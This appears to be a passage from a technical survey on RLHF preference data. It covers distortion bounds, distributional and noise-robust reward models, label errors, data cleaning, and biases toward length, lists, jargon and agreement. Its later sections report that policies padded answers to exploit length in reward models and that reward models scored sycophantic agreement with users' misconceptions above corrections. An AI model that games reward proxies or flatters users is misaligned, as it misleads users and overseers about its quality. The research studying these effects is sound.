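The constant k describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. With k = 5, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible responses. The bound is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10. More reliable choices make it worse because they reveal less about strength of preference.

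The proof uses a minority with intense preferences. Take k = 5, and suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the probability of a choice only about four times as far from 50%, because the curve σ levels off. The majority is four times as large, so the two effects nearly cancel and every comparison comes out close to 50/50. The special response is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08, but no method can identify it from these comparisons.

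Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Without a limit on KL divergence, its distortion is at least about k when k is large, and at most the square of the bound above. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with k. This can happen when one popular response appears in most of the training comparisons but the starting model almost never writes it. The scores of the two remaining responses then depend mainly on how each does against the popular one, and a tiny minority who strongly favor the worse of the two can put it ahead. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, achieves the minimum with or without the KL limit.

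The exponential result depends on training comparisons between responses that are very different from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the responses match what the model writes, so the result is a better argument for collecting on-policy comparisons than for abandoning reward models. The analysis also assumes that a utility of 0.1 for one person is comparable with a utility of 1 for another, which preference comparisons can't establish.

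### Scores with a spread

One remedy keeps the binary labels and changes what the reward model predicts. In distributional preference learning, the network gives each response a range of possible values, with a mean m and a spread s. Siththaranjan and colleagues train it by minimizing

loss = −log Φ( (m(chosen) − m(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²) )

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below t. This is close to Thurstone's law, except that each response has its own spread, which can represent differences between people as well as one judge's inconsistency. A second version replaces the normal curve with separate probabilities for a set of evenly spaced values.

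They tried the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option above 0.8 was worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the other half, so its average value still equaled its number. Ordinary training followed the Borda count, which drops sharply at 0.8. An option at 0.79 wins 89% of its comparisons, while one at 0.81 wins only about 46%. The distributional model correctly gave the options above 0.8 a large spread.

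A developer can tell from the spread that hidden context is affecting the preferences, but not what that context is. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest scoring responses by a low percentile of the predicted range, which they tested on HH-RLHF as a protection against harmful answers. This makes sense when the danger is that some people would find a response terrible. It would not help the low-income students, because the grant information has a small negative value for most customers, and a low percentile reflects only that value.

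Zhang and colleagues trained a version that also uses ties and grades of preference. It treats the difference between two responses' values as a normal distribution and counts a difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. When the two responses have equal means, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences if the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, but 20% ties and strong preferences from 23% of annotators on each side if it is 2. A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a gap of zero, so it couldn't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement.

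They measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen one that annotators agreed on. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
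| Mean and spread, binary labels | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, with ties and grades | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset improved the AUROC by about 0.16 with little or no loss of accuracy. Part of that gain comes from a baseline below chance, and a model with an AUROC of 0.65 still misjudges many individual pairs. The version trained on binary labels alone predicted preferences much less accurately than the better version. The two versions also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the method depends on richer labels than most datasets contain.

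Even a rough detector can help decide what to review. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests in which a language model grades the responses. Of these, 21 were divisive because people could disagree about whether to comply or refuse, and another eight because the request was unclear.

### Learning who wants what

A developer could also record some of the hidden context. Shirali and colleagues find that if each comparison comes with a second one from the same anonymous person, a developer can approximately correct DPO's objective to bring it closer to average value. If every type of person labels every pair, an exact correction exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no DPO-style loss can use the other pairs and still arrive at the right policy. The alternative is to train a separate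 reward model for each type and average the scores, which takes more compute and storage. For the admissions chatbot, separate models would show that the poorer students' gap is larger.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* instead uses a collection of reward models whose votes split in the same proportions as the annotators' votes on each pair. For the chatbot's customers, four of five models might favor leaving the grant information out and one might favor showing it. This preserves the minority view, which a single score would hide, and the method doesn't require knowing who the annotators are. But the shares on each pair don't show which views the same people hold. If half of people prefer the shorter answer in one pair and half prefer plain text in another, these could be the same people or different ones. The shares also don't show how much the minority has at stake.

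Averaging and voting matter most when everyone must receive the same policy. A chatbot with user accounts can respond differently to different people. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ask how well such a chatbot can serve many groups at once. This is difficult because groups overlap. One person may be a parent, a coffee expert and over 60. Their algorithm maintains one policy per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After a comparison, it updates all of those policies together.

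With enough data, the distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole population also holds for every group, with distortion measured against the best single policy for that group. If a group's members share a favorite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

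Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, turning the ratings into one simulated comparison per person. Average distortion in the worst-served of six groups was 1.08 with the algorithm, 1.28 with Nash learning on the whole population, and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Nash learning on the whole population raised average satisfaction but left some groups worse off than random serving would have.

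In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the new algorithm and 1.36 with Nash learning. Both tests used only a few fixed options, and the researchers chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average. The gains show how much information about groups can help when it predicts preferences, but a user's age or profession may not predict them for most requests.

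### The case for one shared standard

Adapting to each user is not always possible or desirable. A developer may know nothing about the person asking, and Shirali and colleagues note that a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual preference on questions of truth or safety. In the conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined, one user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. A reward model fitted to that user would learn to reward worse information. Errors also contribute to 14% to 24% of contested pairs, and a system that treated every dissenting vote as a legitimate preference would preserve those errors.

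Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, tried to learn the preferences people share. They trained one reward model on five datasets and treated the preferences specific to each dataset as drift from a shared reward. Their method reweights the datasets at every training step to limit that drift, and it reduced calibration error. They also found that larger models handled mixed preferences better, among models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. However, people would not necessarily endorse the preferences the datasets share, since annotators everywhere may make the same mistakes.

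A developer can also choose a rule as the shared standard instead of an average. For example, the model might ask for clarification whenever a request is ambiguous, or refuse whenever some users would consider an answer unsafe. Zhang and colleagues found that automated grading penalizes models that follow such rules. On the divisive WildBench prompts, the judge preferred the complying response in every dispute over refusal, and it rejected the response that asked for clarification in five of six cases.

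The two approaches can be combined. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which users adapt a model to their liking within certain common rules. Length, layout and technical level, which account for much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, are natural candidates for adaptation because one person's preference for short answers doesn't affect anyone else. Help with a dangerous act is different because it can hurt people who never used the model. But someone still has to set the bounds, and people disagree about guardrails too. Collecting more comparisons can show how many people are on each side of that dispute, but not whether the majority should decide for everyone.

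## Wrong and unstable labels

Annotators can disagree about which response is better even when they want the same things. An annotator may click the wrong button, an error that is equally likely to favor either response. An annotator who misses a factual error tends to favor the more fluent response, so these mistakes bias the labels toward fluency. Someone choosing between two greetings may have no preference and might choose differently the next day. The dataset stores all of these choices as ordinary binary labels.

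### Random slips

Suppose that a share p of careful choices would favor A over B, and that each label flips at random with probability e. A then wins

observed share = e + (1 − 2e)p

If each label is flipped with probability e = 0.2, a true preference share of 90% appears as 74%, and a share of 50% stays at 50%. Flips move shares toward 50%, but as long as e is below 0.5, the response that most people prefer is still expected to get most of the labels.

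The score gap shrinks, in this case from 2.20 to 1.05, and large gaps shrink most. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.57, a gap of 3 becomes 1.22, and no gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Gaps of 7 and 10, the values used earlier for a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, become 1.383 and 1.386. Even a small rate of slips therefore removes most of the information about strong preferences that choice frequencies could provide.

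Smaller gaps also make the policy shift less toward better responses. In the earlier example with a gap of 3, flipping 20% of the labels would raise the share of worse responses from 4.7% to 23%. A developer can lower β to compensate, but this doesn't restore the relative sizes of the gaps.

Flips also raise the amount of data needed. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) derive a requirement that grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels flipped. By that rule, 20% flips require 2.8 times as many comparisons as clean labels, and 40% flips require 25 times as many. The damage depends on how easily the model can tell good responses from bad ones. In their experiments, models learned to recognize statements that express a given trait. Accuracy held up at much higher flip rates when statements with and without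 the trait had very different embeddings than when the embeddings were similar.

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose that 60% of annotators would prefer A on reflection, but something about B sways 30% of those annotators into choosing it. A then wins only 42% of the labels, and the order reverses. Only 18% of the labels are wrong, and if the same number of errors had fallen at random, A would still have won 56%. Collecting more labels with the same bias only reinforces the wrong order in the reward model. Close contests are the easiest to reverse. A response with 60% support loses its majority once B sways 17% of its supporters, while one with 90% support can lose 44% of its supporters and keep its majority. Length and flattery are the best-known sources of this bias.

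Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if annotators err more often when the better response is in one position, the effect on training is the same as random label flips at the average error rate, because swapping the two positions doesn't change the comparison. This result covers an annotator who tends to click the left button, provided that neither kind of response appears on the left more often, but it doesn't cover one who favors a particular model's style, because the style moves with the response.

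In real data, the error rate probably also varies from pair to pair. Nishimori and colleagues point out that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses than very different ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single flip rate with a probability that depends on features of each pair.

### A ceiling on measured accuracy

Test labels contain mistakes too. If a reward model agrees with people's considered choices on a fraction a of comparisons, and a random fraction e of the test labels are flipped, its measured accuracy is e + (1 − 2e)a. Im and Li cite an estimate that 25 to 30% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong. At that rate, a perfect reward model would score only 70 to 75%. With 25% of labels flipped, two models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% would score 65% and 70%, halving the measured difference between them. A model can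 score above the 70 to 75% ceiling only if the label errors are predictable and it learns to reproduce them.

Sensible disagreement between people also limits how many labels a model can match. If 70% of people prefer one response in every pair, no model can match more than 70% of individual labels.

Recent reward models score higher on a test with cleaned labels than on one built from real human choices, by about as much as one would expect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.7% on RewardBench, but 70.6% on PPE Preference, which is built from real human choices. RewardBench's creators had removed wrong labels by hand, according to *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025). If the model were equally good on both tests, the whole difference would be explained by 26% of the labels in PPE Preference being flipped. No particular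 score should be taken as the highest that wrong labels allow, however, since the earlier open reward models in the same comparison scored between 59% and 64% on PPE Preference and still had room to improve.

### Answers without a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially unrelated answers. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF data also contains non-attitudes, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine people's preferences.

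In the PRISM dataset, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores were inconsistent, meaning they differed by at least 15 points, in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

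Both percentages include some reasonable changes of score. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect their harmfulness, such as the age of the children involved. The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and 29% of their scores differed by more than 15 points. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version.

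To find out why people's scores changed, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For instance, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and then evasive. Four cases looked like inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

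The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This result is less informative than it seems, because they used that category for content on which they could imagine no stable preference. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to binary labels. Someone who scores a response at 87 one day and 54 the next might prefer it to the alternative on both days. But a forced choice can also hide that an annotator has no preference. If a share n of annotators have no preference and choose at random, and a share p of the rest prefer response A, then A wins n/2 + (1 − n)p of the labels. The result would be the same if everyone had a preference and labels flipped at rate n/2. So data in which 40% of annotators guess look the same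 as data in which 20% of labels are flipped by mistake. If the annotators without a preference lean toward the longer answer instead of choosing at random, the errors favor that answer. When no annotator has a preference between two responses, random choices do no harm, because they lead the reward model to score the two about equally.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. They then simulated panels of five annotators who labeled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

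This result used a different measure of consistency, which compares how much a person's scores vary across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much a random selection of that person's scores varies. An annotator who scores all privacy questions alike can therefore look more consistent than a careful one who distinguishes mild questions from serious ones. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on the filtered data, so they did not test whether doing so would improve it.

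### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Many researchers try to correct for errors during training, which requires an estimate of the flip rate e. They can't get one from single labels, because a response that wins 74% of its comparisons could have 90% support and 20% flips, or 74% support and no flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that e is between 5 and 20% in most real annotation, which is below the estimate for HH-RLHF. Corrections also require assumptions about how people err. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) show in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that wrong assumptions about annotators' behavior can produce badly tuned policies.

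Let L(g) be the ordinary loss, −log σ(g), for a score gap g between the chosen and rejected responses. Two common changes are

label smoothing: (1 − e)L(g) + eL(−g)

noise-corrected loss: [(1 − e)L(g) − eL(−g)] / (1 − 2e)

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) credits the smoothing formula to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. With e = 0.2, the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, so training doesn't push the model all the way to certainty. This limits the influence of any one label but doesn't correct flipped labels.

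Averaged over many random label flips, the noise-corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. It becomes useless as the flip rate e approaches 0.5, because its denominator goes to zero. It also has a weakness when each pair has only one label. With e = 0.2, its gradient factor never falls below 0.33 however large the gap, so a network flexible enough to fit individual pairs can keep widening their gaps.

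Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build the flip formula into the reward model's prediction. Up to a constant, their loss is

−log[e + (1 − 2e)σ(g)]

If e is 0.2 and the chosen response scores 3 points below the rejected one, the gradient factor is 0.12, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary loss. Labels that strongly conflict with the model's scores therefore have little effect on training.

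Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses to avoid estimating e. A loss is symmetric if its values at g and −g always add up to the same constant, as with 1 − σ(g). Random flips then rescale the average loss and add a constant, so the same scores remain best. The method preserves the order of responses but not the size of the gaps between their scores. If 60% of people choose A, the average loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, just as it would if everyone chose A.

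### What happens to the trained policy

Both teams trained 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models on comparisons from HH-RLHF after flipping some of the labels at random. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained policy's responses.

| Training loss | Nishimori, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | Wang, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
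| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| Noise-corrected | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Symmetric, 1 − σ(g) | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | – | – | – |
| Flip formula in the prediction | – | – | – | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

The data may already have contained errors before these flips. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random would leave 45% wrong, so ordinary DPO did surprisingly well in the first experiment. This may be because Nishimori and colleagues compared the policy with reference responses. A starting model that already beat those responses would keep a high win rate even if it learned nothing from the labels. Wang and colleagues compared the policy with its own starting model, so a policy that had learned nothing would win half the time.

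The noise-corrected loss made no difference in the first experiment, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true rate of added flips. It helped a great deal in the second experiment, where Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method. Part of that improvement may have little to do with correcting labels, because an older squared loss that makes no allowance for flips averaged 81.8% across two datasets and all three flip rates, compared with 71.4% for ordinary DPO and 84.7% for the noise-corrected loss.

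Wang and colleagues tested separate reward models by having the starting model write 20 responses, letting the reward model pick one, and comparing that pick with the starting model's default response. With the Llama model, smoothing and the noise-corrected loss both had an average win rate of 75.7%, barely above the ordinary loss at 75.5%, while their own loss reached 79.4%. With a smaller Qwen model and 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, the ordinary reward model's picks were worse than the default responses, winning only 43.9% of the time.

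Accuracy on held-out pairs can miss such damage. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), added noise slightly raised the test accuracy of one version of the method, but its win rate fell. Noise can sometimes help. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reports that deliberately flipping about 27% of labels and using the noise-corrected loss gave better results than ordinary DPO without the flips. The flips may help by acting like label smoothing and limiting over-optimization, but the improvement has not yet been confirmed on a larger dataset.

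Most of these experiments flip labels at random, which is the easier problem. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also flips them according to response length, creating a bias toward short answers. A method that gives less weight to pairs with fragile margins outperformed existing noise-robust losses under both kinds of flip. The experiments measured accuracy on test pairs, not the quality of a policy's responses.

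### Asking again

Asking the same person the same question twice can separate slips from disagreement between people. If someone has a settled preference and slips independently 20% of the time, their two answers match 68% of the time, by the formula used earlier for two annotators. In the small three-day retest described earlier, people repeated 51 of the 75 choices they had called much or slightly better, which is also 68%. The two percentages may be equal by coincidence, since some of those people could have changed their minds.

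Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but with 20 repeats the standard error of an agreement rate near 68% is about 10 percentage points. That many repeats per person is enough for a pooled estimate of e but too few to rank individual annotators. Repetition also can't detect a steady bias, because someone who always prefers the longer answer will make the same choice each time.

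A developer can instead ask several people about each pair. If everyone shares the same preference but mislabels 20% of the time, a majority vote of three people is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. But when errors tend to favor one response, a larger panel makes the result less accurate. In the earlier example, A wins 42% of single labels although 60% of people prefer it, and it wins only 35% of votes by panels of five.

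Extra labels on the same pair also use money that could buy new comparisons. By Im and Li's rule, three labels on different pairs, each with a 20% chance of being flipped, are worth about 1.1 perfect labels, while a majority vote of three such labels on one pair is worth about 0.6. Labeling new pairs therefore gives more information if the aim is only to learn a shared order, but several labels per pair are better for measuring how far people disagree.

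### Removing doubtful pairs

Developers can also look for wrong labels after collecting the data. Yeh and Li tested 13 cleaning methods by training a Llama 3 policy with DPO on each cleaned dataset. One approach trains eight reward models on the same data from different random starting points, averages their score gaps, and treats the pairs with the lowest averages as mislabeled. Another combines the votes of six existing reward models. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the policy's responses.

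| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Lowest average gaps, removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest average gaps, flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Most of six models object, removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six models object, flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six models object, removed | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

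Removing suspicious pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. Flipping a correct label creates an error, while removing the pair only loses a comparison. The majority vote did best on all four datasets. The eight models trained on the data gave smaller gains, perhaps because they had all learned the same systematic errors.

Some of the results are hard to explain. Removing only the pairs to which all six models objected is milder than following the majority, yet it halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, a method that selected complex prompts without looking at the labels achieved more than half of the improvement from the majority vote, so better label quality may not explain all of it. The final scores also came from a reward model, which favors cleaning methods that rely on similar models.

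Skywork-Reward-V2 applied curation on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets. Annotators checked a small set under a strict protocol, using search engines to verify facts and running code to test it. Language models then labeled similar pairs using the human judgements as examples, focusing on the kinds of pairs the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds, reward models and language models filtered the rest without further human help, leaving 26 million pairs.

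The best Qwen-based model, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, averaged 79.3% across seven tests. The best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the amount and the quality of the data. They also compared several reward models based on the same 27-billion-parameter model, and the versions with modified losses did worse on average than the original. That comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that improving the data may help more than modifying the loss.

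### When cleaning removes a minority

Suppose 70% of people prefer the shorter answer on many similar questions, and each question has one label. A filter that keeps the labels most reward models agree with will remove most of the labels from the other 30%. Almost all the remaining labels then favor the shorter answer, and the score gap between the two answers, which should settle near 0.85, can grow much larger. The policy then writes short answers more reliably, and this may look like progress on a test scored by another reward model.

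Noise-robust losses can also hide sincere disagreement. Wang and colleagues assume that one response in each pair is always truly better, so their method treats every dissenting label as an error. They advise setting e, the assumed error rate, high if the true rate is unknown. But with e = 0.4, their loss can only represent observed preference shares between 40% and 60%. If 65% of people sincerely prefer response A to response B, the best fit is an infinite gap between the two rewards, as if nobody preferred B.

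Removing a label is easiest to justify when someone can check the answer, for example by running the code. But errors explained only a minority of the contested pairs described earlier, so most disagreements can't be settled this way. For the rest, a developer could return a doubtful pair to the person who labeled it. If that person makes the same choice again and gives a reason that fits the response, the label probably reflects a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators from PluriHarms without giving them this chance, and on average those annotators saw less harm in the prompts than the ones who remained.

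## Length, style and flattery as stand-ins for quality

If annotators compare 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions, always choosing the more accurate answer and ignoring length, they might still choose the longer answer in 700 pairs because accurate answers tend to need more words. The labels record which answer they chose, but not why. Accuracy and length both correlate with being chosen, and a network can detect length much more easily.

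Suppose the network can tell which answer is more accurate in 80% of pairs, whether or not that answer is the longer one. The best-fitting scores then give log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, to the answer that looks more accurate and log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, to the longer one. Padding an answer without changing its content therefore raises its score by 0.85 points. The reward model predicts that 70% of annotators would choose the padded version, although none of them care about length. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would write the padded version about 4,800 times as often as the original, assuming the starting model wrote both equally often.

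The reward model's accuracy on new pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem. Looking accurate adds more to the score than length does, so the model picks the same winner in every pair as it would if it ignored length. If the questions were harder and the network could identify the more accurate answer only 60% of the time, looking accurate would be worth 0.41 points, and the longer answer would always get the higher score. A larger dataset may help the network recognize accuracy, but the longer answer would still get 0.85 points for its length.

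*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an irrelevant feature can acquire weight. In the first, the feature is more common in chosen responses, as in this example. In the second, which the paper calls leakage, the feature is equally common in chosen and rejected responses but varies with the difference in quality between them. Both depend on how the comparisons came about, so collecting more comparisons from the same source won't remove either.

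Real cases are less clear-cut, because length, layout and agreement sometimes help make an answer good. Bias toward any of them can enter through the labels, the reward model or the training of the policy.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to length. It covered three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared long answers; Stack Exchange, with technical answers labelled by upvotes; and RLCD, in which a language model wrote deliberately good and bad responses.

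| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Same, with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

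The labels favored the longer response in only 55.7% of pairs, which justifies a score gap of just 0.23. Yet length accounted for much of the variation in the WebGPT reward model's scores, even among responses to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues traced this to training, during which the reward models learned almost nothing from most pairs and gave them score gaps near zero. Large gaps usually favored the longer response, including in most of the pairs that the model got confidently wrong.

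The policies then exploited it. The WebGPT policy more than doubled the length of its answers, and almost none of its gain in score remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. The most troubling result for RLHF is in the last two rows of the table, where a reward that measured only closeness to a target length did about as well as a trained reward model. The language models that judged these comparisons may be biased toward length, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight WebGPT answers from the starting model gave longer text than training on length did (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out mere repetition and so pushed the policy toward fuller descriptions.

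Developers have since curated their data to reduce length bias, and some recent reward models now have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one that was either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, preferring the shorter wrong one. Correctness is easy to hold fixed in mathematics, but these results give little evidence about essays or advice, where people disagree about how much detail they want.

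### Lists, jargon and familiar phrasing

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate one feature at a time in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest of the content as constant as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choices with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of preference data.

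The labels in that collection already favored lists. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. Responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and disagreed with the human majority about them in about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of cases. The preference for lists therefore seems to come mostly from people, while much of the preference for jargon and vague claims arises during training.

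The correlation between having a feature and being preferred, averaged over the five features, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The rewriting makes each feature unusually conspicuous, which may have put people off. But even labels that accurately record people's taste for lists can't show how much people would like a list after seeing nine others, because an annotator sees only one pair at a time.

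Fein and colleagues also checked whether scores depend on which language model's writing a response resembles. For 4,800 responses, they measured how likely each of ten language models was to produce the text, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with particular language models. Neither team trained a policy to see how far its responses would drift toward lists, jargon or familiar phrasing.

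### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF as a possible source. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

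No single feature shifted the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. The method gives developers a readable list of which features predict preference in a dataset, although the list depends on GPT-4's judgement and on the 23 features the researchers chose.

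Agreeing with the user is not a fault when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade both how much each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. Its datasets included Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries chose among four responses.

| Chosen response was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
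|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding equal pairs, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. HH-RLHF fits that description fairly well. Its more agreeable responses had a 14.5-point advantage when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Chatbot Arena showed the reverse, with a 14.2-point advantage for valid factual claims and 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Visitors to that site judge answers to their own questions, which may make them more likely to favor responses that tell them they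 are right.

A reward model can learn to favor agreement with the user even from data in which that agreement was warranted. If users in the training data are usually right, responses that agree with them will usually win, and the model can detect agreement more easily than it can check the user's claim. The invented dataset confounds length with accuracy in the same way.

Reward models can favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and scored the responses with the reward model behind Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still won 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked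 each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so more labels from people like them might not solve the problem.

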